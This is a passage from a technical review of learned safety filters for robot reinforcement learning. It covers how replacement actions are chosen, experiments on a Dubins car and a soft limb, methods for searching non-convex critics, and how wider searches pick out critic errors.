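In simulations with continuous actions, Sue and colleagues use soft actor-critic to find the replacement action. Its safety actor outputs a distribution over actions instead of a single action. At each control step, the filter runs the critic once to judge the proposed action. If the filter rejects that action, it runs the actor once to get a replacement. The search in effect happens during training, so it adds almost no computation to a control step.

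Sue and colleagues use deep Q-learning on their real robot, a soft limb, and allow it only four actions. The filter compares the four scores and takes the action with the highest. This finds the exact maximum of the learned scores, but only because the robot cannot take any action between those four.

An actor offers no such certainty, because it can settle on a local optimum even if the critic is accurate. *AFU* (2024) demonstrates this with a problem that has a single state and a one-dimensional action. Soft actor-critic's critic quickly learned nearly correct scores, but its actor remained stuck at a local optimum. A filter with this fault would execute a poor action even though its critic correctly scored a better one higher. *Mitigating Suboptimality of Deterministic Policy Gradients in Complex Q-functions* reduces the problem by training several actors and executing whichever of their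 actions the critic scores highest.

The actor can also lag behind the critic. After new data lower the critic's score for a dangerous action, the actor may keep recommending that action for some time. *Value Improved Actor Critic Algorithms* (2024) explains that small updates to the actor keep learning stable but leave it short of the best action under the current scores. The paper also proves that steady improvement does not guarantee an optimal policy, even when every policy is evaluated exactly, because the improvements can become infinitely small.

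Korkmaz and colleagues explain that actor-critic methods replace the maximum in the training target with the expected score of the action the actor chooses. A weak actor therefore also lowers the critic's scores, while the bonus for randomness in standard soft actor-critic raises them. As a result, a score of zero may no longer separate recoverable from irrecoverable states.

The filter's rule does not check the actor's action. Scoring that action would take one more run of the critic and would show when the critic rates the replacement worse than the original.

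### Results in simulation

The first test was a double integrator, a mass on a line whose acceleration the controller sets. The mass had to stay within 2 metres of the centre and below 3 metres per second, with an acceleration of at most 2 metres per second squared. A mass moving towards the position limit from one metre away can stop in time only if its speed is 2 metres per second or less. Because the problem is simple, the exact set of recoverable states is known. At a threshold of zero, the learned safe set lay entirely inside the exact one, so the critic classified no irrecoverable state as safe. At a threshold of 90, the learned set was even smaller.

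This test is easy for a filter because the task was to reach a point inside the safe region. In the second test, a Dubins car (a simple model of a vehicle that steers but cannot move sideways) had to reach a goal near the corner of a square area, but the shortest path crossed a forbidden circle with a radius of one metre. The filter used a threshold of 67.38. The safety rate is the share of 100 episodes that ran to full length without a violation, and the figures are means and standard deviations over ten training runs.

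| Method | Task return | Safety rate |
|---|---|---|
| Task policy without constraints | 46.38 ± 20.37 | 1.7% ± 5.1% |
| Risk-sensitive policy optimisation | 13.37 ± 4.61 | 85.5% ± 13.8% |
| Task policy with a large penalty for violations | −2.10 ± 8.49 | 100% |
| Lagrangian relaxation (a penalty whose weight adapts during training) | 2.84 ± 2.34 | 100% |
| Task policy with the safety filter | 7.08 ± 3.37 | 100% |

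The filter had the highest return of the three methods that never violated a constraint, although the spreads of their returns overlap. Its return was only about 15% of the unconstrained policy's, but that policy violated constraints in nearly every episode, so that return is not a realistic target for a safe car.

Sue and colleagues also put the filter behind four controllers that had not trained alongside it. It prevented every violation by three of them, including one that chose actions at random. With the fourth, which used the common algorithm PPO, the safety rate was 98.8%. They attribute the remaining violations to the safety actor, which draws its action at random from a distribution. Executing the centre of that distribution would remove this source of error, though the centre might not be the highest-scoring action either.

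### Raising the threshold to make up for an inaccurate critic

The exact theory sets the threshold at zero, but the car needed 67.38. The theses describe a way to find such a value by experiment. It starts from a random state with a positive score and lets the safety actor control the system for a full episode. If the system survives, the search moves to a state with a slightly lower score, and if it fails, to one with a higher score. The steps get smaller each time the outcome changes, until the score settles. After repeating this from several starting states, the method keeps the highest result. (Both theses credit this search with the value of 67.38, while the conference paper attributes it to a sweep over possible settings.)

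The test is whether the system survives when the safety actor controls it, so the resulting threshold accounts for the actor's weaknesses as well as the critic's errors. But the procedure has to place the system in chosen states and let it fail repeatedly, which is practical only in a simulator.

The threshold may have to be so high because the learned scores contain errors. Suppose they are never wrong by more than e. An accepted action then has a true score above ε − e, so a threshold of e is enough to prevent false acceptances. Choosing a safe replacement requires a higher threshold. The action with the highest learned score can have a true score up to 2e below the true maximum, so it is certain to be safe only if V(s) is above 2e. One step adds at most 1 to the score, so a threshold of 3e + 1 guarantees that V is above 2e in the state after an accepted action. If e is 20, that threshold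 is 61. The guarantee covers only the first replacement, because a series of replacements could bring V down to 2e or below.

A higher threshold makes the filter intervene earlier, when the system has more room to recover, but does not improve the replacement action. In the car experiment, raising the threshold increased safety but reduced task return. At a high threshold, the filter interrupts the task more often, and each time it substitutes the safest action it can find, even if a small correction would have been enough.

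### The soft robotic limb

The real-world test used a silicone limb that bends when an electric current heats one of its four metal coils. Too much bending can overheat and damage the coils, so the filter had to keep the bend below 30 degrees. The limb is difficult to model because the current can heat the coils but they cool only on their own, and because the limb's response depends on how warm they already are.

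The team learned a simulator from recordings of the limb and trained the critic in it. According to Sue, the simulator's typical error was 8 to 15 degrees, or a quarter to a half of the permitted bend. They used the critic on the real limb without further training. The task controller was a fixed 33-second sequence of movements that, without the filter, took the limb outside the limit.

With a threshold of 90, the filter kept the limb within the limit. Choudhary reports that lower thresholds let the limb reach the unsafe region, and that the average time to reach it, over five trials per threshold, increased with the threshold. The filter therefore worked despite a poor simulator, but it was very conservative. If the critic used a discount of 0.99, as the limb's other controllers did, the highest possible score was 100, and a threshold of 90 accepted only actions that let the limb stay close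 to its resting position.

The limb's critic also departed from the theory because its input, two bending angles and their rates of change, did not include the time t. Without t, the critic can learn only an average penalty for each state. This average behaves much like a fixed penalty, so the argument for a threshold of zero no longer applies. The input also left out the temperature of the coils, so it could be the same for a warm limb that was about to bend further as for a cool one.

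### What outright maximization ignores

The highest-scoring action depends only on safety. Because the reward l(s) increases with distance from danger, the safety actor learns to move as far from every limit as it can, even when the goal is close to one. The task policy then resumes and may propose the same unsafe action again. Sue and Choudhary both warn that this conflict can end in deadlock. Tabbara and colleagues saw a similar problem with their robot-arm filter, which stays closer to the proposed action. When the task controller followed a fixed plan, the arm tended to jitter in front of an obstacle and never finished the task.

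The rule also picks the replacement without regard to its distance from the proposed action. A proposal that scores just above the threshold passes unchanged, while one that scores just below it may be replaced by a completely different action. Oh and colleagues criticise this kind of filter for its abrupt, jerky interventions, which can confuse a human operator.

Sudden changes can also make a robot less safe. Chuang, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Dexterous In-Hand Object Pose Reaching with Learned Safety Filters*, tested several filters on a simulated 16-joint robot hand that had to move a rubber duck into a series of positions without dropping it. Without a filter, the hand reached 92.1% of its goals and dropped the duck on 9.1% of them. A filter that switched to the safety actor's action reduced drops only to 8.2%, and the hand reached only 79.3% of its goals. Another filter used the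 same type of critic and actor but chose actions between the proposed one and the safest one. Its corrections were about a third smaller on average, yet the hand reached 87.4% of its goals and drops fell to 6.6%. The comparison covers only one object and one setting of the switching filter.

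## Searching a non-convex score: the cross-entropy method and mixed-integer programming

A safety actor may have converged to a local optimum. A filter can avoid relying on the actor by searching the critic directly at every control step. The difficulty of this search depends on the shape of the score.

### Why acceptable actions can form separate regions

Suppose a car is heading straight for an obstacle. The only control is the steering a, from −1 (full left) to 1 (full right), and the driver proposes a = 0. In this state, a worst-margin critic gives the score

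Q(a) = max{ 1 − 5·|a + 0.7|, 0.4 − 2·|a − 0.4| }

This function has two peaks. Steering left at −0.7 leaves 1 metre to spare, and steering right at 0.4 leaves 40 centimetres. With a threshold of zero, the critic accepts steering from −0.9 to −0.5 and from 0.2 to 0.6. The car hits the obstacle if it steers between these ranges. Driving straight scores −0.4, and steering at −0.15, the average of the two peak actions, scores −0.7.

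A *concave* score cannot have such a gap. Concavity means that the score halfway between two actions is at least the average of their scores, so the midpoint of two acceptable actions is always acceptable too. A concave score also has no lower peaks where a search could get stuck. Papers usually call a score that isn't concave *non-convex*.

Neural critics are generally non-convex because the true values they learn often have several peaks, and because ordinary training does not prevent the network from learning extra peaks. In robot grasping, for example, a Q-function may be high for movements towards either of two objects and low for a movement into the space between them (*QT-Opt*; Kalashnikov, Irpan and colleagues, 2018). Networks built to have a single peak are easier to search, but Kalashnikov and colleagues consider them a poor fit for such tasks.

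### Following the slope uphill

*Gradient ascent* starts from some action and repeatedly moves it in the direction that raises the score:

a ← a + η · dQ/da

The derivative dQ/da is the slope of the score at the current action, which a program can compute from the network, and η sets the step size. With η = 0.02, a search that starts at −0.4 finds a slope of −5 and moves left by 0.1 per step, reaching the peak at −0.7 in three steps. A search that starts at the driver's proposal finds a slope of +2 and reaches 0.4 in ten. (The step size then has to shrink, or the search will jump back and forth across the peak.)

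| Start | Score at the start | End | Score at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.9 | 0.0 | −0.7 | 1.0 |
| −0.4 | −0.5 | −0.7 | 1.0 |
| −0.2 | −0.8 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 0.0 | −0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 0.9 | −0.6 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

Gradient ascent from any start to the right of −0.3 ends on the lower peak. This is harmless when the threshold is zero, because the lower peak is acceptable. But if the engineers raise the threshold to 0.5 to allow for errors in the critic, gradient ascent from the proposal stops at an unacceptable action, and the filter may report that no acceptable action exists, although −0.7 scores 1.0. Random restarts reduce this risk. A start drawn evenly from the whole steering range reaches the higher peak 35% of the time, so the probability that ten such starts all miss it is 1.3%.

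To keep the correction small, a filter can stop climbing once the score reaches the threshold. With a threshold of zero, climbing from the proposal at 0 stops at 0.2, the nearest acceptable action. Climbing from a proposal at −0.2 also stops at 0.2, although the acceptable action at −0.5 is nearer, because the score at −0.2 increases to the right.

### Actors that inherit the problem

A safety actor learns from the same slope, so it can get stuck even when its critic is accurate. *Neural Actor-Critic Methods for Hamilton-Jacobi-Bellman PDEs* (2025) reports a control problem with a known solution where the critic's mean squared error usually settled near 0.0005, while the actor's settled at about 3.35.

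The remedy of training several actors, from *Mitigating Suboptimality of Deterministic Policy Gradients in Complex Q-functions*, works by removing the peaks that earlier actors have already found. If an actor settles on action a₁, the next actor learns from a modified score:

Ψ(a) = max{ Q(a), Q(a₁) }

This raises every lower score to the level of a₁. In the steering example, an actor stuck at 0.4 produces a modified score that is flat at 0.4 except for one peak between −0.82 and −0.58, so the next actor has no lower peak to get stuck on. But the actor has no slope to follow where the score is flat, so Jain and colleagues train a smooth network to approximate Ψ.

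They tested this on seven tasks, including some with simulated robots that could use only actions inside randomly placed spheres in the action space. The simulator replaced any other action with zero force. Their method outperformed a single actor, a group of independent actors and a cross-entropy search. When they removed the extra actors from a fully trained agent, its performance fell sharply, which means the remaining actor could not find the best actions even with a good Q-function. In one comparison, extra actors raised the return from about 1,100 to 3,500 and doubled the running time. On ordinary versions of the robot tasks, where the scores had simpler shapes, a single actor did just as well.

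These were reward Q-functions, and a forbidden action had no effect. The results are good evidence that actors get stuck when usable actions form separate regions, but they do not measure how often a safety actor causes an accident because it is stuck.

### The cross-entropy method

The *cross-entropy method* searches with a whole group of candidates and does not use the slope. It usually represents its current guess as a Gaussian (normal) distribution over actions:

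1. Draw n candidates from the Gaussian.
2. Score them with the critic.
3. Keep the k best, known as the *elites*.
4. Replace the Gaussian's mean and standard deviation with those of the elites.
5. Repeat from step 1 for a fixed number of rounds.

Step 4 chooses the distribution that gives the elites the highest likelihood (*Follow the Winners*, 2026). This is the same as minimising cross-entropy, which gives the method its name.

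The table shows two searches of the steering score, each with six candidates per round and two elites. Both start from a Gaussian with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.5, and they differ only in their random draws. Scores are in brackets.

| Search | Round | Mean and standard deviation | Candidates | Elites |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0, 0.5 | −0.75 (0.75), −0.55 (0.25), −0.20 (−0.80), 0.10 (−0.20), 0.30 (0.20), 0.70 (−0.20) | −0.75, −0.55 |
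| A | 2 | −0.65, 0.1 | −0.82 (0.40), −0.73 (0.85), −0.68 (0.90), −0.64 (0.70), −0.57 (0.35), −0.50 (0.00) | −0.68, −0.73 |
| B | 1 | 0, 0.5 | −0.45 (−0.25), −0.25 (−0.90), −0.05 (−0.50), 0.25 (0.10), 0.45 (0.30), 0.65 (−0.10) | 0.45, 0.25 |
| B | 2 | 0.35, 0.1 | 0.19 (−0.02), 0.28 (0.16), 0.33 (0.26), 0.38 (0.36), 0.44 (0.32), 0.52 (0.16) | 0.38, 0.44 |

Search A finds an action that scores 0.90, close to the maximum of 1. Search B settles on the lower peak. Its first round included −0.45, from which gradient ascent would have climbed to the higher peak, but the method discarded that candidate because it scored badly. By the second round, any action on the left that scores higher than the lower peak is more than nine standard deviations from the mean, so further rounds would only locate the lower peak more precisely.

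Larger batches make this failure less likely. A single draw from the starting Gaussian has a 12% chance of landing in the acceptable range on the left. Six draws all miss it 46% of the time, but 64 draws all miss it in only about one in 4,400 searches. As with resampling, larger batches help less when there are more controls. If an acceptable region on a seven-joint arm were equally narrow in every joint, only one draw in 2.4 million would land in it, and the method would depend on finding a slope in the score that leads there.

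The elites can also come from both peaks. If they are −0.55 and 0.35, the new Gaussian has a mean of −0.1, which scores −0.6 and steers the car into the obstacle. The search can recover in the next round because the standard deviation of 0.45 is wide enough to reach either side. But it might stop before then, so the filter should execute the best candidate it has scored rather than the mean of the final Gaussian.

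### Ranking by threshold and distance

So far the search has looked for the highest-scoring action. To find the nearest acceptable action, it has to take account of both the threshold and the distance from the proposal. One way is to subtract a distance penalty from the score and rank candidates by

Q(a) − λ · |a − a_proposed|

In the steering example, where the proposal is 0, no value of λ in this formula picks out 0.2, the nearest acceptable action. If λ is below 2, the best action is −0.7, the same as with no penalty. If λ is above 2, the best action is 0, the proposal that the filter has just rejected.

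A *constrained* cross-entropy method applies the safety threshold first. *Conservative and Adaptive Penalty for Model-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes a version that plans sequences of actions. If enough candidates satisfy the safety constraint, the elites are the highest-reward candidates among them. Otherwise, the elites are the candidates with the lowest safety cost, which moves the search towards safety. A filter could use the same rule but rank candidates by closeness to the proposal instead of reward. *Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards* (2023) extends this kind of ranking to several constraints. It compares candidates first by how many constraints they violate, then by the size of the violations, and then by reward.

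*Constrained Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Robust Cross-Entropy Method* (2020) explains why, near danger, discarding unsafe candidates before refitting works better than penalising them. Suppose the method needs ten elites, but only four candidates are safe. With a penalty, six unsafe candidates also become elites and pull the mean towards danger, so the next round contains more unsafe candidates. If the method discards unsafe candidates instead, only the four safe ones determine the next Gaussian. In the paper's experiments, which used the same models and settings for both methods, discarding led to fewer constraint violations than a penalty did.

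Disconnected regions are also a problem for this rule. In the first round of search A, the acceptable candidates are −0.75, −0.55 and 0.30. The two nearest to the proposal are 0.30 and −0.55, so the new mean is −0.125, in the middle of the gap. This is likely whenever a rejected proposal lies between two acceptable regions, because the nearest acceptable actions are then on both sides of it. *Conservative and Adaptive Penalty* executes the mean of its final distribution, which would be dangerous for a filter in this situation.

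### QT-Opt: 128 evaluations for each grasping movement

The best-known systems that search a Q-function in this way were built to maximise reward, not safety. In QT-Opt, Kalashnikov and colleagues used the cross-entropy method to control robot arms picking objects out of a bin. Their Q-function takes a camera image and a proposed action and estimates the chance of a successful grasp. Each action is a set of eight numbers that specify how the gripper moves and rotates, whether it opens or closes, and whether to stop.

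For each movement, the program draws 64 candidates, fits a Gaussian to the best six and draws another 64 from it, for a total of 128 evaluations. The network receives the image at its first layer and the action only partway through, so a program can process the image once and repeat only the later layers for each candidate.

QT-Opt runs the same search during training to find the best next action for the Bellman target. It has no actor because Kalashnikov and colleagues considered actor-critic training too unstable for an experiment of this size. The data came from 580,000 grasp attempts by seven robots, and about 1,000 parallel jobs ran the searches that produced training targets.

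The robots grasped 96% of objects they had not seen in training, compared with 78% for an earlier method. Without a final stage of training on 28,000 new grasps, the success rate was 87%. Kalashnikov and colleagues suggest that the new grasps let the system quickly correct scores that were too optimistic. Such an error can make a robot miss an object, but in a safety critic it could cause an accident.

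Two rounds of 64 candidates were enough for eight action dimensions, but the paper describes the cross-entropy method as only moderately robust to local optima, and only for low-dimensional problems.

### Cross-Entropy Guided Policies: copying the search

*Q-Learning for Continuous Actions with Cross-Entropy Guided Policies* (Simmons-Edler, Eisner and colleagues, 2019) aims to keep the benefits of the search without its computation at run time. It uses the cross-entropy method during training to collect data and compute Bellman targets, while training a policy network to copy the actions the search finds. After training, only this network controls the robot. The search starts from a Gaussian with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 in each action dimension, squeezes the candidates into the permitted range and returns the best one it has scored.

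An episode of HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner with six controls, took 2.35 seconds with the policy network, 6.3 seconds with a two-round search and 10.1 seconds with a four-round search. An episode usually has 1,000 steps, so these times come to about 2, 6 and 10 milliseconds per step, including the simulator. All three would fit within a control step of 33 milliseconds. More processors could score the candidates within a round simultaneously, but each round must wait for the previous one.

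The copying network performed slightly better than the search it copied, and it was best or second best on all five benchmark tasks. Training was also more reliable than with a network that followed the critic's slope. Simmons-Edler and colleagues suspect the slope-following network settled on local maxima.

However, copying the search can create a new problem when the best actions form separate regions. Training minimises the squared difference between the network's action and the search's, so the network learns to output an average of the search's actions. Simmons-Edler and colleagues expect this averaging to remove random noise from the search. But if the search in the steering example returned −0.7 and 0.4 half the time each, the network would learn to output −0.15, which hits the obstacle. A filter that used such a network would need to score the network's action before executing it.

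### Little direct evidence from safety critics

There is little direct evidence on using the cross-entropy method to search a model-free safety critic. Srinivasan and colleagues mention it only as a possible way to find informative actions during pre-training. The closest recent systems also rely on a learned dynamics model.

*Safe Reinforcement Learning with Minimal Supervision* (2025) uses the cross-entropy method to choose a short sequence of actions. The predicted chance of violating a constraint must be low at every step, and the sequence must be likely to end in a state from which the system has succeeded before. The network that recognises such states can't score actions, so the planner needs a dynamics model to predict which states a sequence leads to.

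*Safe Planning and Policy Optimization via World Model Learning* (2025) uses a constrained cross-entropy method to choose plans under a limit on predicted safety cost. With a very strict limit, the system explored too little and hardly learned its task, but violations rose steeply when the limit was looser. Longer-range cost estimates gave better protection than short-range ones, which could detect a violation too late. This supports using a long-range safety score but does not show how well the search would work without a dynamics model.

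The language-conditioned filter of Tabbara and colleagues searches a safety critic without predicting the next state for each candidate, but it draws candidates only once and never refits its sampling distribution. In a block-stacking task, it scores 100 actions from the safety actor and 100 random variations of the proposed action. In two other tasks, it scores only the 100 variations. If none is acceptable, it executes the safety actor's average action. Refitting could help when acceptable actions are rare, but it would add another round of scoring to the control step.

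### Exact maximization: CAQL

Gradient ascent and the cross-entropy method provide no way to check whether the action they find has the highest possible score. *CAQL* (Ryu, Chow and colleagues, 2019) showed that an exact search is possible for a common type of network, again using reward Q-functions. It does this by writing the network as a set of linear equations in which some variables must be either 0 or 1.

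A *ReLU* (rectified linear unit) is a simple network component that computes z = max(0, u), where u is a weighted sum of its inputs. It is either off, with z = 0, or on, with z = u. If the program knew which units were on, the score would be a linear function of the action, and a standard solver could maximise it easily. A *mixed-integer program* is an optimisation problem in which some variables must be whole numbers, and here a variable ζ records whether each unit is off (0) or on (1). If u can range from a lowest value L to a highest value H, with L negative and H positive, four linear conditions describe the unit exactly:

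z ≥ u,  z ≥ 0,  z ≤ u − L·(1 − ζ),  z ≤ H·ζ

Setting ζ = 0 forces z to be 0, and setting ζ = 1 forces z to equal u. The solver looks for the action and switch settings that together give the highest output.

A small ReLU network can represent the steering score exactly:

Q(a) = 4.5 + 5a − 10·max(0, a + 0.7) + 7·max(0, a + 0.3) − 4·max(0, a − 0.4)

A solver can use *branch and bound* to find the best action without trying all eight settings of the three switches. It first lets each ζ take any value between 0 and 1, which makes the problem easy to solve and gives an upper limit on the score of about 2.4. It then splits the problem into two cases, with the middle unit off or on. With the unit off, a is at most −0.3 and the best score is 1.0, at a = −0.7. With it on, a is at least −0.3 and no action can score above 0.4. Since 0.4 is less than 1.0, the solver can discard the second case, which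 proves that −0.7 is the best action.

The same program could find the nearest acceptable action by minimising the distance from the proposal, subject to Q(a) ≥ 0. For a proposal at 0, this gives exactly 0.2. The program could also prove that no action satisfies Q(a) ≥ 0, which sampling cannot do.

The drawback is that, in the worst case, computation time grows exponentially with the number of units. Ryu and colleagues used networks with only 48 units, compared with 512 in SQRL's critic, but even 48 units have about 280 trillion possible switch settings. Ryu and colleagues also limited the range of each action in the harder tasks to keep the exact search manageable.

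They trained agents with each of the three search methods and compared them on simulated robots. The table gives the average return with the best training settings and the median time for one search.

| Task (number of controls) | Return: exact | Return: gradient ascent | Return: cross-entropy | Time in milliseconds: exact | Gradient ascent | Cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper (3) | 460 | 428 | 417 | 84 | 0.09 | 0.38 |
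| Walker2D (6) | 289 | 296 | 305 | 105 | 0.09 | 0.41 |
| HalfCheetah (6) | 719 | 736 | 687 | 263 | 0.09 | 0.30 |
| Ant (8) | 413 | 443 | 451 | 88 | 0.11 | 0.34 |
| Humanoid (17) | 460 | 623 | 530 | 71 | 0.14 | 0.64 |

The exact search took about 110 to 890 times as long as the cross-entropy method, and its median time in every task was more than twice a 33-millisecond control step. Its times also varied widely, which is a problem for a filter with a fixed deadline. The median for Humanoid fell to 40 milliseconds when the solver was allowed to stop at a nearly optimal answer, with a tolerance that tightened during training.

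A separate network, trained to reproduce the best actions, controlled the robots, so the returns measure how each search affected learning. The returns varied a lot between runs, with standard deviations of 55 to 224, so most of the differences between the searches are uncertain. In Hopper, exact search had a clearer advantage when Ryu and colleagues averaged over all 320 training runs, including those with poor settings. Its average return was 352, compared with 252 for gradient ascent and 242 for the cross-entropy method.

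In Ant and Humanoid, exact search had the lowest return of the three. Ryu and colleagues suspect that such a small network could not represent the Q-function accurately in these complex tasks, and that finding the true maximum of an inaccurate Q-function made learning worse.

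## Why a wider search can pick the critic's mistakes

A more thorough search of an inaccurate critic can give worse results because an action's learned score is its true score plus an error. A search for high scores therefore finds actions with large positive errors as well as truly good ones, and the more actions it compares, the larger the errors it can find.

### A batch of unsafe candidates

Suppose a filter scores a batch of candidate actions with a worst-margin critic and applies a threshold of zero. Every candidate is unsafe, with a true score of −0.5, so the filter should reject them all and use its fallback, even if safe actions exist elsewhere in the action space. The critic's errors are independent and normally distributed, with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 0.2.

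A false acceptance needs an error of at least 0.5, or 2.5 standard deviations. The probability of such an error is p = 0.0062, about one candidate in 161. The critic correctly rejects all n candidates with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, so the chance of at least one false acceptance is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

| Candidates | Chance of at least one false acceptance | Expected largest error (standard deviations) | Expected top score |
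|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6% | 0 | −0.50 |
| 10 | 6% | 1.5 | −0.19 |
| 100 | 46% | 2.5 | 0.00 |
| 2,000 | 99.9996% | 3.4 | +0.19 |

A similar argument gives the expected largest error. If Φ(x) is the probability that one error is below x, then all n errors are below x with probability Φ(x)ⁿ. This is the distribution of the largest error, and the table gives its mean. The mean never exceeds √(2 ln n) standard deviations, so it grows slowly with n. Going from 100 to 2,000 candidates adds only 0.9 standard deviations, but that is enough to raise the expected top score clearly above the threshold.

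The same formula describes the benefit of a wider search when p is the chance that a sampled action is truly safe. *Goal Retrieval versus Action-Value Ordering* (Singh, 2026) uses it to describe the harm. If a policy sometimes proposes bad actions that the critic scores above all others, a large enough batch will almost certainly contain one, and the search will choose it.

### The optimizer's curse

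*The optimizer's curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) describes this effect in decision analysis, where people estimate the value of several options and take the one with the highest estimate. In one of the paper's examples, quoted in the Effective Altruism Forum's entry *Optimizer's curse*, three options are all worth exactly zero, and each estimate has an independent normal error with a standard deviation of one. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85, so the chosen option falls short of its estimate by 0.85 on average. This bias comes from choosing the highest estimate, since each estimate is unbiased on its own.

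The expected disappointment shrinks as the true values of the options move further apart. Smith and Winkler's (2007) correction to the paper replaced some of its simulation results but kept this conclusion. A safety filter's search is therefore more trustworthy when some actions are much safer than the rest.

Smith and Winkler recommend Bayesian methods, which pull each estimate towards the value expected beforehand. If candidates' true scores have a mean of −0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.2, and the critic's errors have the same standard deviation, the best estimate of a candidate's true score is halfway between −0.5 and its learned score. A learned score of +0.2 becomes −0.15, and a candidate needs a learned score of +0.5 to reach zero. If errors are equally large everywhere, this correction doesn't change the ranking of candidates and has the same effect as raising the threshold.

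The curse also affects training. In *Issues in Using Function Approximation for Reinforcement Learning*, Thrun and Schwartz (1993) found that Q-learning systematically overestimates values when it uses an approximator such as a neural network. They derived conditions under which this overestimation can make learning fail and supported the theory with experiments.

The cause is the maximum over next actions in the training target. Suppose an action leads to a state where all 100 actions have a true score of −0.5, as in the batch above. The exact target for that action is −0.5 if the present margin is positive and discounting is negligible. But the highest of the 100 learned scores is zero on average, so training moves the action's score towards the threshold. The error can then spread backwards to earlier states. The worst-margin equation caps the target at the present margin g(s), but this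 gives little protection because g(s) stays positive until failure. SQRL's critic avoids this bias by averaging over the policy's next actions instead of taking a maximum.

### Errors shared by neighbouring actions

A neural network tends to make similar errors on similar actions. If it overrates steering at 0.30, it probably overrates 0.31 by a similar amount, so scoring both gives the search little extra chance of finding a large error. Suppose errors stay similar over a distance of 0.1 and steering runs from −1 to 1. A batch of 2,000 candidates then contains roughly 20 independent errors, and the chance of a false acceptance is about 12%, whereas it would be nearly certain with 2,000 independent errors.

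This protection weakens quickly as controls are added. With two controls and the same distance, there are roughly 400 independent errors, and the chance is 92% if the candidates cover the whole space. With seven joints, there are more than a billion independent errors.

Shared errors also persist over time. If the critic's errors were independent from one control step to the next, a critic with a 12% chance of falsely accepting an unsafe action would almost never do so ten times in a row. But a real network's errors change little when the state changes little. The optimizer can therefore find the same false optimum at every step, and the machine repeats the same kind of unsafe action until it fails.

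Errors can also be much more concentrated than a normal distribution allows. *Goodhart in the Planner* (Bakshi and Bose, 2026) derives a bound that holds for any distribution of errors. If the errors of N candidates have a standard deviation σ across the batch, the selected candidate's error can exceed the average by at most σ√(N − 1). It reaches this limit when one candidate is badly overrated and all the others have the same small error, as with a narrow spurious peak. The limit is about 10 standard deviations for 100 candidates and about 45 for 2,000, compared with expected values of 2.5 and 3.4 for independent normal errors.

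They also prove that if the errors vary across the candidates at least as much as the scores do, no method of selecting by score is guaranteed to beat a random choice. The batch of unsafe candidates meets this condition, since its scores differ only because of errors.

### Actions missing from the data

A critic's value estimates can be accurate for actions similar to those in its data, but its largest errors are likely to occur where it has no data, and there the estimates can be arbitrarily wrong. Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2018), in *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration*, call this *extrapolation error*. Learning algorithms select actions by their estimated value without accounting for the estimate's accuracy.

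A safety critic can have this problem even with a large dataset. *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function* (2025) points out that a critic trained mostly on the safety actor's behaviour gets little training on the actions a task policy would propose. *Certified Safety Curation* (2026) likewise warns that a safety Q-function's scores are meaningful only for actions taken by the policy that generated the data. In its tests on a simulated hopping robot, the average cost over three runs was 29.1 when data was selected with an action score and 18 when it was selected with a score of the state alone. The paper calls this difference only suggestive because results on that robot vary a lot between runs.

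Searching a few candidates can help while searching many does harm, because the critic's errors are larger for some actions than for others. Suppose half the candidates are familiar and safe, with a true score of +0.3 and errors with a standard deviation of 0.1. The other half are unfamiliar and unsafe, with a true score of −0.5 and errors with a standard deviation of 0.4.

| Candidates in total | Expected best score, familiar and safe | Expected best score, unfamiliar and unsafe |
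|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.36 | −0.27 |
| 20 | 0.45 | 0.12 |
| 200 | 0.55 | 0.50 |
| 4,000 | 0.64 | 0.87 |

With up to 20 candidates, the highest-scoring action is usually safe. With 200, it is nearly as likely to be unsafe as safe, and with 4,000 it is usually unsafe. If the critic's errors were the same size for safe and unsafe actions, the highest-scoring action would usually be safe for any number of candidates.

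### Experiments with more candidates

The clearest recent experiments use critics that score task success or reward. At run time, a robot's policy proposes N actions and the robot executes the one the critic scores highest, a procedure known as *best-of-N*. The search is the same as in a safety filter, but a wrong choice usually causes a failed task instead of an accident.

*Reinforcement Learning Enables Scaling Generalist Robot Policy Improvement* (Korniak, Bagatella and colleagues, 2026) reports that best-of-N can improve the performance of vision-language-action models, large networks that turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. When the critic was trained on a wide enough range of tasks, best-of-N also improved performance on tasks outside the training set. Training the policy to produce actions that the critic scores highly worked even better.

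*Adjoint Guidance Flow* (Kim, Jun and colleagues, 2026) reports that the same procedure, best-of-N, changed success rates by between −0.4 and +1.6 percentage points in two smaller setups. With a larger model, MolmoAct2, average success fell from 75% without a critic to 4.3% with four candidates. The table shows two of the four groups of tasks. The predicted advantage is the critic's score for the chosen action minus its average score for the batch.

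| Task group | Success without a critic | N = 4 | N = 8 | N = 16 | Predicted advantage, N = 4 to 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | 75.4% | 10.4% | 2.0% | 0.6% | 0.224 to 0.446 |
| Spatial | 75.8% | 5.8% | 1.2% | 0.2% | 0.253 to 0.438 |

The critic gave the robot's chosen actions higher scores with every increase in N. Kim and colleagues checked that the candidates were independent and that they had not reversed the ranking by mistake, and they attribute the collapse to actions that the critic's training data covered poorly. Small random errors are unlikely to cause such a fall with only four candidates, so the critic probably overrated some kinds of failing action systematically. When the robot instead made only small corrections along the same critic's slope, average success rose to about 76%.

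The amount of training data can decide whether more candidates help. Bakshi and Bose trained a scorer on pairs of actions, labelled by which was better, for two simulated robot-arm tasks. With 500 labelled pairs, choosing the highest-scoring of 16 randomly perturbed actions, instead of taking a single one, lowered the return from 755 to 530 on a drawer-opening task and from 878 to 375 on a plate-sliding task. With 2,000 pairs, or with a perfect scorer, selection beat a single perturbed action at every number of candidates tested.

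Ordinary accuracy tests did not reveal the problem in a related experiment with planned sequences of actions. The scorer ordered 88% of unseen test pairs correctly, but across the sequences the planner was comparing, its scores had a correlation of only 0.07 with the true returns. A test set drawn the same way as the training data can miss the actions a search will find, so the critic needs to be tested on the candidates the search produces.

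Singh measured the effect in a two-dimensional problem where the exact value of every action is known. The training actions and the best action always lay inside a disk, but 71% of the candidates lay outside it. Singh compared a critic trained using a Bellman equation to *contrastive* critics, which learn to recognise the goals an action leads towards.

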